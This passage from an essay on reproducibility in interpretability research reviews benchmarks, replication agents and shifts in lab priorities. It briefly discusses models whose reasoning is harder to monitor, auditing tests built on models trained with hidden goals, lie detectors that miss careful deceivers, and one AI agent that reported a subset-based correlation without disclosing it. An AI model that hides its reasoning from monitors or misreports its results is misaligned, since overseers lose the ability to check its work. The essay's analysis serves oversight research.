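Cammarata's new position also needs checking. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses have one main function. He warns that this figure depends on the chosen thresholds, and he works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability. If he is right, much of the effort on SAEs went into a problem that modern networks mostly don't have, but if he is wrong, the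 field will need years to correct another attractive result.

### Repairs so far

Benchmarks are the most direct way to supply the missing score. SAEBench, from 2025, tests SAEs in eight ways, some of them practical, and showed that better reconstruction did not reliably make an SAE more useful. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), also from 2025, ranks methods for finding circuits and for locating particular variables inside a model. On the second task, SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. People within the field produced these results, which are the sort a reality check should produce.

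A correction has stuck when most researchers follow it, somebody enforces it, and more findings survive re-testing. The two benchmarks lack at least consistent enforcement. More than a year after both had appeared, Lan and colleagues still saw no widely accepted and consistently enforced standard for checking interpretability experiments.

Lan and colleagues propose a permanent review platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and objections too small for a paper, and others could comment or revise at any time. Useful advice, such as running every method on a random model, would gradually become guidelines. The platform would also record which earlier claims a result depends on, so that if one proved wrong, readers could see what else was in doubt. This would help with results like Cammarata's circuit, which so much later work relied on. But Lan and colleagues offer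 no reward for the work beyond the community's interest, and the reproducibility challenge in machine learning survived largely because universities gave students credit for it. The platform is still a proposal, so there are no outcomes to judge.

Automated checking has progressed further. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project, re-runs its code, tries to replicate the results and checks whether the findings extend to new models or data. They tested it on 30 projects, and more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure.

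That figure is weak evidence about published papers, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects and people had produced ten. The scoring was also strict, since the system checked each project three times and a checklist item had to pass every time. If each check wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, three independent checks would fail it at least once 14% of the time, and a flawless project with ten such items would have a 79% chance of at least one failure.

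Human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others that the reviewers had missed. If all 51 are real, the reviewers caught 63% of the known failures and the program caught 86%. The reviewers were members of the team that built the program, and only one examined each project, so a larger outside panel might have done better. The program's agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it.

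In one project, an AI agent tested a circuit on only some of the examples and reported a correlation of 0.66 with the full model. MechEvalAgent repeated the test and got a higher correlation, 0.72, but readers of the agent's report had no way to know that the 0.66 came from a subset.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that attempts replication in the strict sense. It received one claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and had to design its own experiments. It scored 92.2% for carrying them out and 86.5% for analysing the results, ahead of Claude Code on both. Both scores grade the quality of the work, and the second partly rewards agreement with the original paper, so neither measures how many of the 16 claims are true.

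No conference appears to require either kind of check before accepting an interpretability paper. So far the checks have only been demonstrated, but they take little effort and could become routine quickly.

Two companies have changed their practice the most. One is Google DeepMind, whose team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal after disappointing results with SAEs. It now asks its researchers to pick a concrete task that tracks a safety problem and to start with simple methods such as prompting and probing. They are to invent a new method only when these baselines fail, a discipline that recommender researchers lacked.

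Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining all of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

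His other reasons concern the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, companies will depend more on tools that read internal activity and will lose one of the few independent ways to check those tools.

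These two teams have made practical tests their default, which is more than the benchmarks or proposals have achieved. But nobody outside the companies enforces the change, and it will take a few years to see whether the new findings last longer than the old ones. Both teams also now work to a shorter horizon, so if full understanding is possible but needs ten years of work, neither is organised to find out, although some of their researchers may continue to try.

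### What each precedent would predict

If interpretability follows deep reinforcement learning, its statistical practices would improve only partly. Researchers would build good tools for measuring instability and some papers would use them, but no conference would require a minimum number of runs, and the problem would return with the next popular method. The tools already exist. Méloux and colleagues proposed 100 resampled datasets as a standard for circuits, and Mahale registered his plan in advance. But even the basic software has gaps. Mahale also found that one of seven documented scoring options in his software did not run on the software's own standard task.

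Those studies were about instability, however. The sign of real reform would be an ordinary paper that announces a new circuit or feature and reports how often the finding recurred across repeated runs. Newer methods will be a good test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such method, developed at Anthropic. One language model learns to describe a target model's internal activity in words, and another learns to rebuild the activity from the description. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. If a second training run produced different descriptions of the same activity, users would need to know.

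A worse possibility is that interpretability follows recommender systems, where a method becomes popular, a simple tool turns out to work as well, and researchers move to a new method without comparing it with the simple tool. Interpretability has gone through most of this cycle with saliency maps and again with SAEs. It is too early to say whether the methods of 2026 will repeat it, but their developers have at least included controls from the start. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the research paper that accompanies Cammarata's essay, compares neurons with random directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods, and compared AI investigators that had the new tool against baselines. One of the main contributors to that work, Subhash Kantamneni, led the study in which SAE probes did worse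 than logistic regression.

Developers chose these baselines themselves, as the recommender researchers did. It would be worrying if an outside group added one simple alternative, such as a well-written prompt or a linear probe, and this reversed the result.

The best outcome was in image classification, where most researchers settled on one test and the ranking of their models held up on new photographs. Signs of a similar outcome in interpretability would be a benchmark that most papers use, answers that the developers of a method can't see, and rankings that carry over to models the benchmark's designers had never used. MIB's leaderboards are a start, but the field hasn't agreed on what a score should measure. Barez and colleagues distinguish six kinds of interpretability research, from complete reverse engineering to getting models to explain themselves, and a single score is unlikely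 to suit them all.

Agreement seems most likely on narrower tasks, such as finding a hidden fault in a model. Researchers can already train a model to have a secret goal and ask others to discover it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a test of this kind. Such a test has a right answer, and teams without interpretability tools can serve as the baseline. The results can still mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly think about lying, which would do well on an easy benchmark but miss models that deceive more carefully. Organisers could guard against this by building a new set of models each year with different kinds of faults and checking whether the previous year's best methods still perform best.
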